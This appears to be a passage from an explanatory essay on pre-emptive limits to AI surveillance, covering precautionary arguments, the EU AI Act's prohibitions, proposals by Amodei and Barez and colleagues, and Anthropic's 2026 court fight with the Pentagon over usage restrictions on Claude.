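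Design protects much less against abuse when someone takes over the institutions that must approve searches. Suppose a search needs approval from four of five bodies, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of becoming corrupt. The chance that at least four become corrupt is about one in 2,200. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that a single government will replace the heads of all five, the danger is more than 40 times as great. Adding a sixth or seventh body would barely reduce it if the same government could replace those heads too.

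Choosing bodies whose members no one person can appoint would help more. Judges with life tenure are harder to replace than members of a board, and an opposition party has a strong motive to refuse improper searches. A foreign court would be even harder for a ruler to control, but few governments would let foreigners veto their counter-terrorism work. If a search needed every body's piece of the data, one honest body could also make the stored records unreadable by destroying its pieces when a takeover began. But the new ruler would still control the cameras and could make them send readable footage from the next day.

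## The case for restricting AI surveillance before it is fully built

Splitting control of a surveillance system among several bodies doesn't help once a new ruler can replace them all. Some critics therefore want governments to ban certain uses of AI now, before the systems are complete and while much of the harm they fear is still hypothetical. Such bans are also pre-emptive, but they restrict surveillance rather than the people it is meant to catch.

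### The argument from precaution

The argument has five steps:

1. AI is quickly making it possible to watch a whole population and interpret what people do and say.
2. Governments and police come to depend on such systems, which makes them hard to remove.
3. The systems can also take away people's means of objecting, because people may not know they are being watched, and a government can find the organisers of a protest before it starts.
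4. People who wait for clear proof of serious harm may therefore be unable to do anything about it.
5. So governments should set limits early, even though the harm is uncertain.

The second step is only partly true of democracies. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, and in 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that scored people for their risk of welfare fraud. The third step sets surveillance apart from most other technologies. The study of facial recognition in China by Beraja, Kao and colleagues suggests that police cameras can make people less likely to protest, whereas a factory that poisons a river doesn't stop the neighbours from complaining about it. Nobody has shown the same effect of cameras in a democracy.

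David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a more general version of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. This dilemma supports acting early, but it also suggests that early rules will often aim at the wrong thing. For example, the bans on face recognition that American cities began passing in 2019 don't by themselves restrict the use of a language model to read everyone's messages.

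The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a deeper objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), which is that a strict rule against taking risks forbids everything, because doing nothing is also risky. Bostrom's argument for building surveillance early is precautionary too, since a terrible weapon might arrive suddenly and its victims would have no chance to object either. Precaution alone therefore can't decide between building surveillance early and restricting it early, though a ban is usually easier to undo than a surveillance system.

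### What early limits would cost

Police would solve fewer crimes under a complete ban on live face recognition. London's Metropolitan Police reported that the technology led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, with 10 false alerts from more than 3 million faces scanned. Officers might have found some of the people they arrested anyway, but they would surely have missed others.

A ban can fail because voters stop accepting its drawbacks or because police ignore it. New Orleans banned its police from using face recognition in December 2020. After a steep rise in killings, the council voted in July 2022 to allow it for investigating violent crimes. In 2025, The Washington Post revealed that officers had received live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras for two years, apparently in breach of even the looser rules.

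Another objection is that a ban in one country doesn't bind its rivals. This is a strong objection for weapons and foreign intelligence, but a weaker one for domestic surveillance, since reading its own citizens' messages does little to help a country against a foreign army. However, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms with police contracts went on to produce more commercial software, so a country that refuses to buy surveillance tools may give up some technical progress.

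Some sceptics think the harms so far don't justify bans. The best estimate is that Snowden's disclosures had a fairly small effect on how much people read about terrorism, and the board that reviewed the NSA's collection of phone records found no significant intentional misuse. Surveillance in Xinjiang has done far more harm, but under a government that no court or voter could restrain. The more likely one thinks a democracy is to lose those restraints, the more weight one should give to Xinjiang.

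The most serious drawback would be losing protection against mass destruction. A law banning all automated monitoring would rule out even narrow searches for dangerous materials, such as the search of chemical sales described earlier. Legislators could exempt these searches, but the law would still forbid the general monitoring that might be needed against weapons made from common materials.

### Amodei's red lines

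In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei tries to separate the uses of AI that democracies need from those they should refuse. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells the technology he is writing about. He describes four tools that could help someone seize or keep power: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda, and AI that plans strategy. He warns that a powerful AI could read billions of conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly.

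Amodei would completely forbid democracies from using mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens. He thinks autonomous weapons and strategic AI are harder to rule out, because democracies may need them for defence. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a few people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, so he suggests that branches of government other than the executive might have to oversee these weapons.

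His general rule is that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". The rule is hard to apply because autocracies use cameras to catch murderers as well as dissidents, and a democracy that uses them to catch murderers isn't obviously becoming an autocracy.

Amodei argues that the American constitution would probably let the government record every conversation in public places, contrary to the claim that it already forbids mass surveillance. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings until recently, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil-liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

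Amodei may be too pessimistic about the courts. In *Katz v. United States* (1967) the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI needed a judge's approval to record a man in a public telephone box, although people talking on a street corner have less claim to privacy. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore police programme that photographed most of the city from aeroplanes and could trace people's movements. But the planes had flown for six months in 2020, and the city had ended the programme before the court ruled. The delay supports his case for legislating first.

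Amodei also wants to deny advanced chips to China, supply AI to democratic armies and intelligence agencies, and build an international taboo under which the worst uses of AI might count as crimes against humanity. But the agencies he wants to supply are also the ones most able to turn AI on their own citizens. He compares them to an immune system, which people need even though it can attack the body. He also ranks AI companies among the dangers, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres.

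### Tools for the people being watched

Amodei relies mainly on governments to restrain themselves. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, a May 2025 paper by Barez, Friend and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, calls on computer scientists to build protections that don't depend entirely on goodwill. It argues that modern surveillance is hard to oversee because it takes in huge amounts of data, reaches conclusions nobody can explain, makes predictions automatically and acts on them too fast for a person to intervene.

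They propose three kinds of research:

- Privacy methods that limit what a system can learn about any one person, with public logs that prove how officials used it. One target is to train very large models this way while losing less than 3 per cent of their accuracy.
- Explanations with mathematical guarantees. A court could then check, for instance, that a person's ethnicity had no more than a set amount of influence on a risk score.
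- Tools that citizens can use against surveillance, such as software that alters a face enough to defeat recognition, or that disguises patterns in internet traffic.

Barez and colleagues consider the objection that technical safeguards make acceptable what governments should simply ban. They agree that some uses may deserve a ban, but point out that their safeguards would protect people before a ban takes effect, and afterwards if officials ignore it. They also consider the objection that laws matter more than technology, and reply that regulators often can't tell whether an opaque system obeys the law. They admit that a determined government could outlaw the safeguards, force people to hand over data or ignore audit findings.

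Another drawback of face-altering software is that it would hide a bomber as well as a protester. A ban for that reason would take it away mainly from people who obey the law. The audit tools don't have this problem, since they reveal what officials do and don't help anyone evade a legitimate search.

### The European Union's bans

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the largest attempt to put such limits into law. Its prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025. One forbids using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

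The word "solely" and the act's other definitions leave a lot out, as some of the systems described earlier show:

| If an EU country used | Would the ban on crime prediction apply? |
|---|---|
| A risk score for future offending, based only on a person's profile | Yes |
| The same score, added to evidence that already links the person to a crime | Probably not |
| The first version of Chicago's list | Probably not, because it predicted who would be a victim |
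| A program that sends patrols to particular districts | Usually not, because it predicts places, not people |
| A platform like Xinjiang's, built on simple rules | Perhaps not, because software that only follows rules written by people generally isn't AI under the act |
| An intelligence agency's search for future terrorists | No, because the act exempts national security |

Another prohibition bars police from using live face recognition, or other live remote identification of people by their bodies, in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to try to prevent certain attacks, and to search for suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law allowing this, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police may start without approval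 if they request it within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete the data.

The exception for attacks shows how hard it is to keep a requirement that threats be imminent. A threat to someone's life must be "specific, substantial and imminent", but a threat of terrorism need only be "genuine and foreseeable". This resembles the American shift in 2002 from imminent to expected attacks as grounds for war, although the exception only allows police to scan a crowd.

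The ban also covers only live identification, so police can record a crowd and identify people in it later, under looser rules. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and use face recognition to identify and fine people who attended. Civil-liberties groups said this broke the AI Act, since none of the exceptions covers attending a banned march. But Hungary's system compared still images with a database, so the ban applied only if the comparison happened quickly enough to count as live. The European Commission said it would examine the law. Huge crowds still marched in Budapest that June, and the police later announced that they would not pursue the marchers. The size of the crowd and the police's decision probably protected the marchers more than the AI Act did.

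Fines have been possible only since August 2025, and many governments missed that month's deadline for naming the authorities responsible for enforcement. Companies that break the prohibitions can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But each country decides how far to fine its own public bodies, including the police, at whom these prohibitions are mostly aimed. The national-security exemption is also vague, and Barez and colleagues warn that it is open to challenge and interpretation. A government could move a forbidden system from its police to its intelligence agency and argue that the act no longer applied.

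### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In the United States, the best-known attempt to limit AI surveillance in advance came from a supplier's contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

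That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended. It also thought Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that the law already set the limits and a supplier shouldn't add to them. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* notes that the Pentagon denied any intention to use Claude for either purpose. If that was true, the disputed terms would have had little practical effect on it, and the argument was mostly about who would set limits on future uses.

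On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either label the company a "supply chain risk" or use a law meant for essential industries to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are an odd combination, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that the government needs it.

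Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and told military contractors not to do business with it. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

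Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI's contract also came to include limits on surveillance, but Amodei told his staff that its safeguards were "safety theater". Some workers disagreed with their employers. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, in their personal capacities, and briefs from technology trade groups and 149 former judges.

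### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It won in San Francisco, before Judge Rita Lin, and lost 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| | San Francisco, August 27, 2026 | Washington, September 25, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a supply chain risk | An "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, even with good motives |
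| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Whether Anthropic got a fair hearing | No, it should have had one first | Yes, a chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans | Upheld the other designation |

The rulings conflict more over motive than over the meaning of a supply chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin saw illegal retaliation in much the same events that the appeals court saw as an ordinary disagreement over a contract.

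Lin and the appeals court also differed on whether Anthropic could interfere with the military's use of Claude. Lin found it undisputed that the company can't change, switch off or observe a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The appeals court answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the military can't keep using old ones forever. Both points are right, because Anthropic couldn't stop an operation halfway through but could train the next model to refuse certain work. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why testing wouldn't catch such a change.

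The blacklisting was itself a precaution against what a company might do. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". As with detaining a suspect, it matters whether a milder measure would have worked. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin found no sign that officials had considered milder measures, but the appeals court accepted that stopping all use of Claude was quicker than examining each use.

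Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court called the prospect of a model that stops working in battle "deeply sobering". That is a fair worry about a model that guides weapons, but a much less convincing reason to reject a limit on domestic surveillance, where a refusal would delay an analyst without endangering soldiers.

For now the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude from its systems, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other government and commercial work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse wrote,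 and appeals in the two cases could continue for years.

### Whether a company should hold a veto

Hegseth objected mainly to "unelected tech executives" deciding how the military fights. Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

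The objection has some force, because voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, and a company that may refuse to help with surveillance today could refuse next year to serve a government whose policies it merely dislikes. A few firms supply the most capable models, so their refusals matter more than those of a company that supplies ordinary goods such as boots.

However, refusing to sell a system is a much weaker power than spying on people or arresting them. A state that is refused can buy elsewhere or build its own. Refusal by suppliers may also become more important as AI replaces soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. If a government needs a dozen engineers instead of a thousand analysts, the company that employs the engineers may be one of the few places where anyone can still refuse.

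Whether a veto is defensible also depends on how it works. Anthropic's terms were general rules that the Pentagon could read before signing. Michael claimed that the company had also wanted officials to call it in real time to request exceptions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage rules. If Michael was right, though, that arrangement would have been much harder to defend, because a commander shouldn't have to call a company during an attack to learn whether it approves.

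In practice, the terms gave Anthropic less of a veto than either side implied. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it relied on officials to keep their promise and might never have learned if they broke it. Competition weakened the veto further. If four companies could each do the work, and each had an even chance of refusing, all four would refuse only one time in 16.

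The September ruling makes refusal even less likely. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That is the company's view of a case it lost, but large firms with military contracts will notice what happened to Anthropic when it refused.

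A company's veto is therefore a poor substitute for a law. A statute against domestic mass surveillance would bind every supplier and the government's own engineers, and voters could change it. Amodei and his opponents could both support such a statute in principle, since he asks for legislation and they say the law should set the limits. Until Congress acts, "all lawful uses" includes any use it has not yet prohibited.

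### Stopping agencies from buying their way around warrants

Government purchases of personal data are the clearest example of a practice Congress has considered banning but hasn't. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, first introduced in 2021, would stop police and intelligence agencies from buying certain records, such as location histories, that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Other bills would have added a similar rule to Section 702, which Congress renewed that month without one.

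The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that the exceptions were unworkable and that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy the same data. The point about adversaries had some merit, but Congress dealt with part of it within days by barring data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to countries including China and Russia. The point about private companies is weaker, because an advertiser can't use data about where someone slept to arrest them.

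The bill would barely hinder detectives who already have a suspect, because they could ask a judge for that person's records. It would make it harder to search everyone's records in the hope of finding a suspect. These searches are where bought data helps most against an unknown attacker, but they are also its use that is most like mass surveillance. Police could still ask a court for permission to identify phones that had been near two bombings, but an analyst couldn't browse a whole city's movements for anything that looked odd.

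In 2025, with no federal ban in place, Montana became the first state to restrict purchases of this kind by its own agencies, but a state can't bind the FBI or the Pentagon. Even a federal ban would probably not cover number-plate cameras, which photograph cars on public roads, and it would not cover recordings the government made itself, such as the recordings of street-corner conversations that worry Amodei.
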